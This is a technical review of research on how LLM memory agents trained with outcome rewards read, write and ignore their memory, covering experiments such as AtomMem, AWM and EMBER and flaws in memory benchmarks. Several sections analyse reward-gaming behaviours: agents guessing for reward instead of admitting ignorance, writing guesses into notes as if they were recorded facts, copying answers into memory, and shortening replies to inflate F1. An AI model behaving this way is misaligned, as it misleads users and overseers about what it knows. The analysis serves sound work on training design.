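*AtomMem* (Huo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often an agent used each memory command as it learned. The agent, an 8-billion-parameter model, reads long sets of documents in pieces of about 4,000 tokens. At each step it can create, update or delete entries in its memory, and it can run a search that returns six of them. One entry, the scratchpad, is automatically included in its input at every step. The model can't see the documents when it gives its final answer, so it has only its memory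 and its priors to draw on.

Huo and colleagues trained this agent with GRPO and an outcome reward based on an exact match on the answer. During training, reads fell sharply while the agent created, updated and deleted more entries. In the plot published with the first version of the paper, reads stay between roughly 0.2 and 0.4 per step over about 100 training steps, compared with three to five new entries per step. The reward did not penalize reading, so training on outcomes alone made reads rarer in this case.

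However, the trained agent doesn't seem to have fallen back on its priors. Its accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia articles, rose from 65.9% before reinforcement learning to 77.8% after it. Taking away both the scratchpad and the store cut the trained agent's accuracy to 25.6%. It still depended on its memory for most of its correct answers, but it got more of what it needed from the scratchpad, which was always in view. Huo and colleagues regard many of the early reads as redundant.

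The trained agent also used the entries it fetched. Replacing the similarity search with a random choice of entries lowered its average accuracy on three question sets from 66.5% to 59.1%. Removing the store lowered it only slightly further, to 57.5%. An agent that ignored what it fetched would have done equally well with random entries.

Results were less reassuring for a version trained without the scratchpad. This agent had to request everything it wanted from memory, and reinforcement learning improved its scores only marginally. It may have failed to learn when to read, written poor entries, or searched for them badly, and we can't tell which from the score curve. Huo and colleagues also found that command frequencies followed different trends when they limited the number of entries the store could hold, so the fall in reads can't be a general effect of outcome rewards.

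### Reads that rose, and tools that nobody used

Reading became more common in an experiment by Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), reported in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four types of long task: shopping, software repair, web research and building machine-learning models. The program clears the model's context from time to time but keeps any files the agent has saved in a workspace. Before each clearing, the agent must write a continuation file that records its progress, and it can choose to save other files too.

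The reward depended only on the tasks. Luo and colleagues found that the agent saved something beyond the compulsory file, read it later and used it in 8.0% of episodes in the first quarter of training and 20.9% in the last. Blanking the files at the first clearing reduced the trained agent's success by 14.1 percentage points on average, so the saved text did affect its performance.

In a comparison training run, the same base model had six dedicated memory tools from an earlier system, AgeMem, instead of ordinary file commands. The model tried these tools in only 53 of 261,941 responses during training, or about one in 5,000, and never completed the full sequence of storing a piece of information, retrieving it and using it.

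One might take this for an agent that had learned to do without its memory. The success rates suggest otherwise. On the shopping tasks, where later purchases depend on requirements from earlier sessions, it succeeded 16.7% of the time, against 97.1% for the agent with files. It had no good alternative to its memory there and paid heavily for not using it. (On software repair, both agents solved 26.6% of the tasks, so voluntary memory may have been worth little in that setting.)

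Luo and colleagues think the dedicated tools were too unfamiliar. Before any training, the model assigned lower probability to calling them than to the equivalent file commands, which are common in the code it had learned from. This fits the $I(1-I)$ factor in the earlier equation for tool use, because training has almost nothing to reinforce if almost no rollout reads its memory. Anyone who saw only the command log would think the agent was skipping its memory, when it had never learned to read it.

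The opposite trends in these two experiments can be reconciled. The *AtomMem* agent began by reading more than it needed to and always had a scratchpad in view, whereas the agent with files began by reading very little, and after each clearing its files were the only record of the details it had lost. In both cases, the amount of reading seems to have moved towards what the task rewarded, as the inequality predicts. Neither experiment used questions that the model could mostly answer from its priors, which is where the theory predicts agents will skip reading most.

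### How much agents ignore without memory training

Agents neglect their memories even when nobody has trained them on memory tasks. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a coding agent made no memory calls in 114 turns, even though its store already held facts relevant to its task and it had memory tools that worked and explicit guidance on using them. The paper concludes that voluntary use of memory doesn't happen. That is too strong, because the agent with files was already using its memory voluntarily in 8% of episodes early in training. But product designers seem to have met the same problem. According to the paper, ChatGPT inserts memories into the conversation automatically, and Anthropic's memory tool adds an instruction to check the memory before doing anything else.

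If memory is inserted automatically, the agent can't skip reading it, but it may still not act on what it receives. Mishra and Mishra tested off-the-shelf models for this on tasks such as issuing an agreed refund. In the hardest tasks, a user states a fact, changes it in a later session, and then requests something that depends on the latest version. The agent was GPT-4.1 mini, and its memory was a similarity search over earlier sessions. The retrieved text included the correct value in 55 episodes, and the agent failed to act on it in 25 of them, which they call an Ignore Rate of 45%.

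This rate is an upper bound because the automatic check searches the agent's commands for the value and can miss one that the agent has reformatted. A person who labelled 100 episodes disagreed with the check on seven, and in all seven the agent had used a value that the check recorded as ignored.

The 25 failures also aren't cases of answering from priors. The values were arbitrary and appeared nowhere else, so the agent had no useful prior. More likely, the search returned the old value alongside the new one without showing which was more recent. An agent that refunded the old amount had read its memory but used the wrong entry. Across the three types of task, success rates were 35% to 70% with the search and 75% to 100% with a store that replaced old facts with new ones.

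Outdated entries can't explain every failure, though. Mishra and Mishra gave the agent complete transcripts of earlier sessions for tasks that required several facts, none of which had changed. In some of these tests, the agent still left out at least one fact in up to half of the episodes. Evidently, a model can fail to combine the information in its input correctly without relying on its own guesses instead.

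In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) used a method called MemUse to examine a much larger sample of 8,000 attempts by coding agents to fix real software problems. The agents used three existing memory systems in four configurations. For each entry that reached an agent, a language model judge compared the text with what the agent could already see, then followed the agent's later actions to decide whether the entry had influenced them. Most entries were irrelevant to the task. Of the relevant ones, 51% to 80% went unused, depending on the system.

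In two of the three systems, most deliveries repeated text that was still in the agent's view, so the agent had nothing to gain from them and these figures should not be read as a failure rate. Agents with memory solved a share of problems within 0.4 percentage points of the share solved by agents without it, a smaller difference than the variation between repeated runs without memory. Ignoring the memory did very little harm on average in this setting, whereas it guaranteed failure in the tasks that Mishra and Mishra designed.

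The judge's ratings are also a matter of interpretation. An agent may do what an entry recommends because it had already planned to, and Xu and colleagues say their verdicts don't establish what would have happened without the entry. They gave the judge the correct fix for each problem, which should help it recognise relevance but doesn't show why an agent acted as it did.

They trained no agents, but one of their findings bears directly on training. Agents failed in 23.2% of the episodes where using a memory helped them, and succeeded in five of the 16 where it hurt them. An outcome reward would have discouraged the helpful uses in the failed episodes and reinforced the harmful ones in the successful episodes. These errors should partly average out over enough rollouts, but they make the reward a very noisy signal of whether any single read helped.

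### What it would take to blame the training

To tell whether training with an outcome reward makes a memory agent ignore what it reads, one has to test the same model on the same questions before training. A trained agent might fail to act on 45% of the correct values in its input, but an off-the-shelf model does the same, so that figure alone is not evidence that training caused the failures.

The contents of the store have to be the same as well. Otherwise a trained agent might appear to have become a better reader when it had only become a better writer, or the reverse. With the store fixed, let $V$ stand for the earlier difference $p_1 - p_0$. The quantity of interest is then

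$$\Delta V = V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}.$$

For instance, a hypothetical agent might score 60% with its memory and 35% without it before training, then 75% and 70% afterwards. It might read its memory as often as before, but the memory now adds 5 points instead of 25. This drop alone wouldn't prove that the agent had begun to ignore its notes, because it may have learned enough to need them less often. Training a second copy on questions that priors don't cover, as in the experiment proposed earlier, would help show whether the choice of questions caused the drop.

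None of the experiments described so far makes this comparison in full. The Stanford students compared citations before and after GRPO, but they didn't report the trained model's accuracy with the passages removed. Huo and colleagues tracked reads throughout training but removed the memory only at the end. When removing a trained agent's memory causes only a small loss in performance, as with MemHarness, the result is ambiguous because the loss might have been equally small before training.

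Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *SCLATE*, tested a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training it with existing memory systems. The trained model wrote richer notes, and its accuracy on a held-out test that simulates 30 working days rose by up to 11.8 percentage points. Training changed both the notes and the model that read them, so the comparison measures the whole system, not reading alone. Jung and colleagues also report that the model read 6.8 times fewer lines, but that figure refers to files in software projects, not to memory.

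The experiment by Tang and colleagues is still the closest thing to a measurement of $\Delta V$. In it, notes helped a frozen reader far more than a reader trained together with the writer. But the two readers had notes from different writers, and the training didn't use a pure outcome reward.

There is no direct evidence yet that outcome rewards make agents ignore memories they would otherwise have used. Getting some might not take much new work. Luo and colleagues tested their trained agent by blanking its files. Running the same test on checkpoints from earlier in training would show whether the agent came to depend on its files more or less, if every checkpoint started with the same files.

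## Do trained agents stop writing down what the answer needs?

Even an agent that always reads its notes needs to have written the right things in them. If training rewards only the final answer, an agent that can get the answer some other way may learn to write poor notes. The most direct test of this is *AWM* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), short for Answerable Working Memory, which trained one model with and without a reward for its notes. Training on answers alone didn't make the notes worse overall. It may have slightly raised the share of correct answers that the notes couldn't support, but the increase is small enough that it could be due to chance.

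### Notes on a long document

The agent answers questions about long PDFs, which it reads as page images, and it has the question available throughout. Each search returns the three pages that best match its query. After reading them, the agent must add a finding to its notes in at most 40 words, with its page number. It can then search again or answer, within a limit of 15 steps.

Suppose the question asks for a self-sufficiency rate in 2020, and a chart gives it as 4.7%. A useful finding records that figure, but the program also accepts a useless one that says the chart shows trends. An agent that can still see the chart can answer correctly after writing either.

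Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tell the two apart by giving the question and the finished notes to a frozen reader, a 14-billion-parameter text model that isn't given any of the pages. If the reader answers correctly, the notes have what they call memory-only answerability. The same judge scores the agent's answer and the reader's. They tried this method on an untrained 4-billion-parameter agent, using 500 questions whose documents contain the answer. The table shows the four possible outcomes when the program supplied the right pages and the agent didn't have to search.

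| Agent's own answer | Reader's answer from the notes | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 104 |
| Right | Wrong | 77 |
| Wrong | Right | 47 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 272 |

When given the right pages, the agent answered 181 questions correctly, but its notes were inadequate for 77 of them (42.5%). When it searched for pages itself, it answered 172 correctly, with inadequate notes for 43 (25.0%). The paper's main measure is this share of correct answers with inadequate notes, which this report calls the "memory-missing rate". Much of the problem therefore exists before any reinforcement learning. Oddly, the rate was higher when the agent was given the right pages, and the paper doesn't explain why. An agent that searches several times may write more notes.

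The rate also depends on the reader. In 47 cases the reader got the answer from notes that the agent had failed to use, and it may also have failed on notes that were good enough for the agent. When GPT-4o wrote new notes from the same pages, the reader succeeded on 48 of the 77 questions but failed on 16 of the 104 where the original notes had been adequate, so even a much stronger writer wouldn't bring the rate to zero.

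### The page still in view

In another test on the same questions, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues replaced the notes with an empty memory. Only 14 of the 500 final answers (2.8%) were then correct, compared with 2.6% for the frozen reader. World knowledge and lucky guesses can therefore explain only a few of the 77 correct answers with inadequate notes. The agent probably took the rest from the page in front of it.

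This is less certain because, according to the paper, access to the right pages stayed the same whichever memory the agent had. A model that could see those pages should have answered far more than 14 questions, with or without notes. The close match between 2.8% and 2.6% suggests that the answering model saw only the notes. If it did see the pages and still failed, the pages can't explain the 77 correct answers.

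An experiment with single images independently supports the idea that a model can bypass its notes when it can still see the page. In *Seeing with You*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an image with a question in mind, then answer the question using the description. When the model could also see the image while answering from the start of training, it tended to ignore the description. They therefore hid the image during answering for the first 40 of 200 training steps. Without that period, average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 49.6% to 47.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 41.9% for a smaller one. The rewards for different descriptions of the same image also soon became nearly equal, which gave little signal for reinforcing the better ones. The same could happen to notes while the model can still see the page.

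### A reward for adequate notes

The AWM reward depends on both the agent's answer and the reader's. The scorer judges the notes by checking the reader's answer against the reference answer, so nobody has to write reference notes for comparison. A correct answer from the agent earns 2 if the notes are adequate and 0 if they aren't. A wrong answer earns −0.1 if the notes are adequate and −1 if they aren't.

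In a made-up group of eight rollouts on one question, five answers are correct. The answer-only reward has a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.48 across the group, while the AWM reward has a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 1.23.

| Answer | Notes | Rollouts | Answer-only reward | Advantage | AWM reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Adequate | 3 | 1 | +0.77 | 2 | +1.23 |
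| Right | Inadequate | 2 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Wrong | Adequate | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | −0.1 | −0.48 |
| Wrong | Inadequate | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | −1 | −1.21 |

The answer-only reward reinforces all five correct rollouts equally, including the two with inadequate notes. *InfoMem* criticizes outcome rewards for the same reason and, as a remedy, scores the final memory by the information it adds about the answer (*InfoMem*, 2026). The AWM reward discourages the two rollouts with inadequate notes. It would reinforce them in a group where complete failures outnumbered fully successful rollouts by more than about two to one, because their reward of 0 would then be above the mean. An agent therefore gets credit for any correct answer while it is still bad at the task, but needs adequate notes as well once it improves.

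Zhou, Zhu and colleagues describe this as giving priority to the final answer. That holds between two single rollouts, but only by a margin of 0.1, and it needn't hold on average. An agent that always left adequate notes but answered only one question in ten correctly would average 0.11, while one that answered every question correctly with inadequate notes would average 0.

The AWM reward also provides a training signal when every answer in a group is correct but the notes differ, a case in which the answer-only reward provides none. This alone might make training more effective, apart from any benefit of better notes.

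### What changed in training

All three trained versions began with supervised training on 994 worked examples from a larger model. Two were then trained further with GRPO, using the same data and settings but different rewards. The test set was MMLongBench-Doc, which has 1,082 questions on 135 PDFs averaging 47.5 pages, according to *Sculpting the Vector Space* (2026).

| Version | Agent's accuracy | Reader's accuracy from the notes | Memory-missing rate |
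|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 40.8% | 38.5% | 17.7% |
| Then GRPO, answer-only reward | 43.2% | 42.5% | 19.9% |
| Then GRPO, AWM reward | 45.4% | 44.5% | 17.2% |

(The paper's headline accuracies on this benchmark are about eight points higher, at 49.2%, 51.6% and 53.9%. They come from full-size page images, which may explain the gap. On a second benchmark, LongDocURL, the three versions scored 55.7%, 57.4% and 60.1%.)

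After answer-only GRPO, the share of questions the reader could answer from the notes rose by four points, while the agent's own accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. This suggests that the agent had not stopped writing down what the answers need. The memory-missing rate still rose, because much of the improvement in the notes seems to have come on questions the agent got wrong, which the rate excludes.

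The trained agents also kept much better notes than the untrained one. With the right pages supplied, the memory-missing rate was 42.5% before any training, 19.1% after answer-only GRPO and 16.4% after GRPO with the AWM reward. The comparison is rough because the trained agents faced 733 answerable questions and the untrained one 500, but a difference in questions is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Most of the drop probably came from the worked examples.

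The differences between the trained versions are far smaller. Multiplying the accuracies by the number of questions gives about 93 correct answers with inadequate notes after answer-only GRPO and about 84 with the AWM reward. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a 95% margin of error of about 5 points on the 2.7-point difference. The 2.2-point rise from supervised training to answer-only GRPO is no more certain. Matching the results question by question might narrow these margins, but this requires the individual answers.

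Zhou, Zhu and colleagues also do not report repeated training runs, so a second run of the same recipe might have reversed the order. Evaluation adds some noise too. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026) scored one model three times on several benchmarks and found that most scores moved by about a point or less, though one moved by four. It also found labelling errors in MMLongBench-Doc, including a question marked unanswerable that a reader could answer by adding three percentages. The AWM reward lowered the rate by 2.7 points both with and without supplied pages, which is mildly reassuring, but those tests used the same two trained models and many of the same questions.

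The effect varied by question type. The rate fell from 36.2% to 22.2% on questions whose evidence combined text and images, a drop of about nine answers, which is as many as the whole net improvement. It rose from 15.2% to 23.9% on tables, or about five answers. It also rose from 4.8% to 15.8% on questions about page layout, but there were only 32 of these, so the rise amounts to two or three answers. A table may be hard to record in 40 words, but the counts are too small to show that the reward made notes on tables worse.

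About a fifth of the test questions have no answer in the document. The correct response is to say so, which an agent can do with empty notes. The AWM reward cut the rate on these questions from 10.4% to 5.4%, which accounts for about five of the answers by which the two versions differ. We can infer little from this drop about whether the agent recorded evidence.

### Two similar comparisons

In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe an image before answering a question about it. The model then had to answer again from its description alone, and earned a separate reward if that answer was correct. They measured the share of all questions for which the model gave a correct answer but an inadequate description. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the reported average was 9.4% with the extra reward and 10.4% without it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was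 9.8% with the reward and 10.1% without it.

These averages don't match the plain means of the seven benchmark figures in the same table, which are 8.4% and 9.1% for the smaller model and 8.7% for both versions of the larger one. The paper may have weighted the benchmarks by size. Either way, the extra reward barely changed this measure in the larger model. Li and colleagues checked the descriptions with a different model from the one that had rewarded them in training. The AWM experiments used the same frozen reader for both, so the agent may have learned to write notes tailored to that reader.

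*EMBER* (2026) provides stronger evidence that rewarding what an agent stores can improve it. Its 7-billion-parameter writer reads a long text without knowing the question and keeps a limited number of excerpts, and a separate reader answers from those excerpts alone. With answer quality $Q$, the reward for a rollout is

$$R = Q\,(0.45 + 0.25E + 0.15L + 0.10P + 0.05W) - \text{a penalty for exceeding the storage limit}.$$

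$E$ measures how much of the needed evidence the agent kept, $L$ how highly a search ranked it, $P$ how little irrelevant text came with it, and $W$ whether the writes were valid. A wrong answer makes $Q$ zero, so the agent can't earn anything by storing evidence that it never uses. Unlike the AWM reward, this one requires training data with the relevant evidence marked.

On questions about long chat histories, the writer kept 29.7% of the needed evidence when trained with this reward and 26.7% when trained with a reward for answers alone. Its answers scored 0.277 and 0.236, respectively, on word overlap with the reference. Three training runs with this reward kept between 29.1% and 29.7% of the evidence, so the gap is much larger than the variation between those runs, although the answer-only figure seems to come from a single run.

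The reader in *EMBER* never sees the original text, so the answer-only writer can't have kept less because the reader could find the answer there. A likelier cause, which Fei and colleagues also point to, is that a single score for the whole attempt doesn't show which write to memory helped. Poor notes after answer-only training therefore don't prove that the agent has found a shortcut. The comparison also doesn't include an untrained writer, so it doesn't show whether answer-only training made the notes better or worse.

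Writing useful notes is much harder when an agent can't see the question. *EMBER* retrained MemAgent to take notes this way, and MemAgent's score on one test fell from 0.79 to 0.26. The AWM agent always sees the question, so its results may not generalize to assistants that don't.

### Guesses in the notes

Using a frozen reader avoids a deadlock in which neither writing nor reading earns more reward until the other improves. But, as with Mem-α, the reader can still answer correctly from its own priors when the notes are useless. This hardly matters on the AWM test questions, where the reader scored 2.6% with an empty memory, but the paper gives no such figure for the training questions. *CapRL* (2025) measured the harm from this problem in image captioning, where it rewards captions by whether a text-only model can answer questions from them. Training on questions that the text model could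 often answer without a good caption lowered average performance by 1.1% compared with training on a filtered set.

A more serious problem is that the reward can favor an agent that records its own guesses. Suppose an agent is asked where a user lives, finds nothing in the documents and guesses London, which is right 30% of the time. If it leaves the guess out of its notes, the notes are inadequate, and it earns 0 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of −0.7. If it writes "lives in London" in its notes and the reader repeats this, it earns 2 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of −0.1. Writing the guess down never lowers the reward. In a store that the agent keeps for later tasks, the guess would look like a recorded fact.

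In a version of this problem that Miao and colleagues call "answer shortcutting", the model puts the final answer in its description of the image and leaves out the evidence. A separate model checks for this and sets the reward to zero when it finds it. *Rosetta Memory* (2026), which presents a system for sharing memories between different language models, also lists copying a final answer into memory among the observed failures.

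A check of this kind is harder to apply to document notes, because a note that records a rate of 4.7% is both the evidence and the answer, whereas a description of a geometry diagram can leave the solver to work out the answer. For this reason, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues decided against penalising notes that closely matched the final answer. The reward doesn't penalise length either, although *CapRL++* (2026) added such a penalty because a long caption is more likely to contain the answer. The 40-word limit on each finding gives the AWM agent less room to improve its chances this way.

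They did look for copied answers, but only in the notes that GPT-4o wrote for the untrained agent's questions. After they removed every set of notes containing the exact reference answer, 304 of the 500 remained. The reader could answer from 98 of those (32.2%), so copied answers can't explain every success. The count doesn't cover notes by the agents trained with the AWM reward, which are the agents with an incentive to include guesses.

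A stricter reward would check each finding against the page it cites. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) uses a reward model that does this for conversations, scoring whether the turns a note cites support what it says. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues rejected such a check for training because judging every finding separately adds computation and noise. They acknowledge that their reward measures whether the notes can produce the answer, and that the notes may still contain unsupported claims. They also didn't try a second reader, and they trained only one size of model. Filling those two gaps would take new runs or tests, but anyone with the trained agents' existing notes could check how many of the findings appear on the pages they cite.

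## How many questions can be answered without the memory?

An outcome reward can train an agent not to use its memory only if the agent can answer questions without it. No-memory accuracy ($p_0$ in the earlier inequality) is the share of questions an agent gets right when its memory is removed or empty. It is about 2% on one set of questions about invented users' lives and more than 50% on some tasks that depend on general skill.

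The high figure comes from *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026). Its agent turns plain-language questions into database queries and stores past attempts to reuse on similar tasks. The agent's weights never change, so it isn't trained by reinforcement learning. On the BIRD benchmark, it got 52.4% right without a memory and 54.0% with a memory of attempts it had graded itself. A penalty above 0.016 per read would have made skipping this memory the better policy. Lowering the grades of doubtful attempts raised accuracy to 56.9%, so the memory's small benefit was partly due to what it stored.

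### Public facts

MemAgent's main training questions come from HotpotQA, whose answers are in Wikipedia. Each training document mixes the relevant articles with unrelated ones, about 200 in all. Language models learn a lot of Wikipedia during pretraining, so they can answer some of these questions without the document.

Yu and colleagues tried to remove questions that a model could answer without the memory before they began training. They gave 80,000 questions, without any articles, to two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, and discarded a question if either version got full marks on at least one of two attempts. This removed about half the questions. They used the first 32,768 of the remaining questions for the first and longer stage of training.

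About half of the questions were answered correctly in at least one of four attempts, so the average accuracy of a single attempt must have been between 12.5% and 50%. The AtomMem agent's accuracy on HotpotQA without its memory was 25.6%, which is within this range.

The filter removes questions the models answer by lucky guess as well as those they know the answer to. If each of the four attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$, a question remains with probability $(1-p)^4$. That is 66% for a question the models get right one time in ten, and 6% for one they get right half the time.

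It has two gaps, though. Yu and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter agent on the same questions, and it probably knows some answers that the smaller models didn't. This doesn't seem to have helped it much, since it scored 80.5% on the shortest documents and the 7-billion-parameter agent scored 81.3%. But each score is based on 128 questions, so the margin of error is about 7 points.

The filter also misses partial knowledge, because it tests only whole questions. A model might know that Adriana Trigiani lives in Greenwich Village but not that she directed *Big Stone Gap*. It would fail the question without the articles, so the question would stay in the training set, but the model would need to note only the director's name to answer it. An agent can therefore learn to leave out half the evidence even on questions that pass the filter.

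### Invented lives

Two benchmarks for conversational memory avoid public facts. LoCoMo has ten long conversations between pairs of named speakers, which *Locas* (2026) describes as synthetic. According to *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026), its questions ask for things such as a detail from one exchange or the date of an event that a speaker dated only with a phrase like "last week". LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. In its S version, each question comes with about 50 chat sessions, or 115,000 tokens.

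To answer one LongMemEval question, a model must name a playlist that the user created on Spotify. No model could have learned the answer, "Summer Vibes", in training unless the benchmark had leaked into its training data. In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) measured how well GPT-4o-mini, an off-the-shelf model, answers such questions with different kinds of help.

| What the model received | Accuracy on LongMemEval-S |
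|---|---|
| The question alone | 2.2% |
| Randomly chosen pieces of the chats | 3.2% |
| Ten pieces found by a similarity search | 47.2% |
| The same search with a better measure of similarity | 53.4% |
| All the chats | 49.8% |

A newer, stronger model than GPT-4o-mini would know no more about the playlist. The second row shows that text in view doesn't help unless it is the right text. The table also shows how much the search alone contributes. On 88 of the questions, Wang found that Mem0, a commercial memory system, beat the simpler search by 11 points but lost to the improved one by 1.2. A trained agent's lead over a weak baseline could likewise come from its search component instead of its training.

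The evidence for LoCoMo is less direct, because every system in the main comparison by Yan and colleagues has a memory. The weakest system retrieved pieces of the conversation with a simple search, and a language model judge scored it between 12 and 14 out of 100. A model that could guess most of the answers would probably have done better, even if the retrieved text was unhelpful. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) includes a question-only test on a multiple-choice version of LoCoMo, but each question has ten options, so random guessing is already right 10% of the time.

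Scoring rules can also reward an empty memory. LoCoMo includes 446 adversarial questions, 22% of the total by the count in *ATANT v1.1* (2026). *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) points out that replying "no information available" earns full marks on them, so an agent that stored nothing and always gave this reply would score 22% on the full benchmark. Yan and colleagues left these questions out, as many others do. LongMemEval also has unanswerable questions, and the instructions printed in *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) tell the judge to accept a statement that the information is missing.

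A lenient judge can raise no-memory scores further. *We audited LoCoMo*, a company blog post from Penfield Labs, found errors in 6.4% of the benchmark's answer key and found that the judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. The post also notes that LongMemEval-S now fits inside many models' context windows, so a test of memory has to keep the chats out of the context.

### What Memory-R1 and Mem-α trained on

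The two systems that write to memory without seeing the question use very different data. Yan and colleagues used 152 LoCoMo questions for training, 81 for validation and 1,307 for testing. They give the ratio as 1:1:8, which fits these numbers only if it counts conversations rather than questions. The training questions therefore probably all concern the same two speakers. *Memory-R2* (2026), a later system, used two conversations.

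World knowledge doesn't help with these questions, but a model that repeatedly sees 152 questions about the same two people during training may learn the answers. *Locas* shows that this is possible. It deliberately stores LoCoMo conversations in extra parameters, and the model then recalls some of their facts without seeing the conversations. If Memory-R1 learned the answers by accident, its training reward would rise without any better use of memory. Testing on other people's conversations, as Yan and colleagues seem to have done, guards against mistaking this for progress.

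Wang and colleagues trained Mem-α on a broader mixture, which they cut from 4,139 items to a balanced set of 562. Its sources include Wikipedia questions, questions about invented people, classification tasks and book summaries. The frozen answering model may already know the answers to the Wikipedia questions. *Fine-Mem* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reused this data and added five questions about each piece of text, keeping a new question only if a model could answer it from that piece. This filter removes faulty questions but not those a model could answer without the text.

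### Three training mixtures compared

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, directly tested how the choice of training questions affects an agent. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter answering model on 152 LoCoMo questions, on 60 LongMemEval questions, or on both sets combined. The three runs used the same model, method and settings, except that the LongMemEval-only run made an extra pass through its questions. A fixed procedure built the memory bank, and a search always added up to 60 of its entries to the model's input.

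The score is F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On LoCoMo, the untrained model scored 0.119 overall, compared with 0.123 after LoCoMo training, 0.131 after mixed training and 0.120 after LongMemEval training. The LongMemEval results follow.

| Type of LongMemEval question | Questions | Untrained | LoCoMo training | Mixed training | LongMemEval training |
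|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user said in one session | 55 | 0.196 | 0.229 | 0.231 | 0.221 |
| What the assistant said in one session | 39 | 0.106 | 0.163 | 0.159 | 0.149 |
| The user's preferences | 20 | 0.190 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.177 |
| Facts from several sessions | 118 | 0.073 | 0.078 | 0.083 | 0.079 |
| Dates and order of events | 119 | 0.194 | 0.182 | 0.192 | 0.202 |
| Facts that changed | 64 | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.147 | 0.123 |
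| All | 415 | 0.141 | 0.147 | 0.155 | 0.151 |

He et al. conclude that the mixture mainly affects which skills improve, not how much the agent improves overall. They don't claim that any single difference is statistically reliable. The differences are small, and some types have very few questions.

The column headings in their LoCoMo results by question type have also probably slipped by one place. The columns labelled untrained, LoCoMo and mixed average 0.123, 0.131 and 0.120, which are the overall scores for LoCoMo, mixed and LongMemEval training, and the last column repeats the first. If the headings did slip, mixed training did best of the three on every type of LoCoMo question.

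These results don't measure skipping, because the agent always received the entries and He and colleagues didn't test it with an empty memory. The largest improvement, on questions about what the assistant had said, may not have come from memory. The procedure that built the memory bank discarded assistant replies of more than 40 words, so many of the answers may have been lost. With only 39 questions, the improvement could be chance, but better-worded guesses would produce the same pattern.

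Scoring by word overlap (F1) makes that explanation more plausible. Asked about the user's music service, one trained agent correctly named Spotify in a 14-word reply. The reference answer is just "Spotify", so the reply scores only 0.13. Training could therefore raise F1 just by making answers shorter. A language model judge, which scores answers by meaning, rated the model slightly lower after mixed training than the untrained model on both benchmarks. He and colleagues have released their trained models, so anyone could repeat the tests with the memory entries removed.

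### What invented facts leave open

When the user's life is invented, an agent can't answer questions about it from facts about the real world, but it can still guess. One question in LongMemEval is where the user redeemed a $5 coupon on coffee creamer, and the answer is Target, one of the largest American retailers. Another is the size of the user's new Samsung television, which is 55 inches, a very common size. Before training, the model in the study by He and colleagues answered that it didn't have this information. After LoCoMo training, it answered correctly. It may have found the entry in its memory, or it may have learned that a likely guess brings more reward than admitting it doesn't know.

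Questions about synthetic conversations might be especially easy to answer by guessing. When a language model generates the details of a person's life, it may include the most typical shop, hobby or city, and another language model would tend to guess the same ones.

The 2.2% for LongMemEval may therefore be too low for a trained agent. Off-the-shelf models often decline to answer. In Wang's tests, Claude Sonnet declined on 63% of questions even when given all the chats. An outcome reward gives credit for a lucky guess but none for declining, so training should make agents guess more. With an F1 reward, even a wrong guess can earn partial credit. One question asks how many days passed between two events in the user's herb garden, and the correct answer is "24 days". The untrained model declined to answer, while the agent trained on LongMemEval answered approximately 33. A bare answer of "33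 days" would score 0.5 because it shares the word "days", which is already in the question, with the correct answer, while "unknown" would score 0.

A fair test of accuracy without the memory would include the trained agent as well as the original model, with both told to guess when they don't know the answer.

### Answers that contradict common knowledge

On some tests, relying on priors lowers an agent's score. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark that includes a task with conflicting facts. The agent reads a text of up to 262,000 tokens that contains many pairs of statements, each a true statement followed later by a false one that contradicts it. The instructions tell the agent to trust the later statement. Some questions ask for a single fact, such as the country where a tool was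 created, while others require combining several, such as the place where a person's spouse died.

An agent that answers from its priors gives the true answer, which counts as wrong, so the task is much harder to pass by knowledge or by guessing the most common answer. But failures are harder to interpret because the true statement is also in the text. An agent that gives the original fact may have ignored its memory or read the older of two entries. Leaving out the true statement would separate these two causes.

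The benchmark also asks for summaries of novels whose characters have been renamed. This stops a model from recalling the book from the characters' names, although it might still recognise a famous plot.

Published comparisons of trained memory agents leave out the conflicting facts. Ma and colleagues ran MemAgent, MEM1, Mem-α and their own agent on the benchmark's other tasks, where the agents averaged 0.198, 0.071, 0.592 and 0.664 respectively. Wang and colleagues excluded conflicting facts from both training and testing because the available data was too artificial. That is a reasonable objection to using the data as a model of everyday life, but artificial facts are useful for testing whether an agent answers from its memory, because the prior and the memory give different answers only when a fact has been altered.

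The available scores show how guessing alone can get some answers right when a task has few categories. MEM1's memory averaged only about 210 tokens in these tests. MEM1 scored 18% on a classification task with six categories, barely above the 17% expected from random guessing, and 0% on three tasks with 50 to 77 categories.

### Filtering as a remedy

Filtering out training questions that can be answered without the memory, as Yu and colleagues did, weakens the agent's incentive to skip reading it, because reading helps on most of the remaining questions.

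The result depends on the model used for filtering. A question that a 7-billion-parameter model can't answer without the memory may be easy for its successor, so developers have to repeat the filtering for each stronger model. They should probably repeat it during training too, since an agent that has learned to guess will answer questions it declined at the start.

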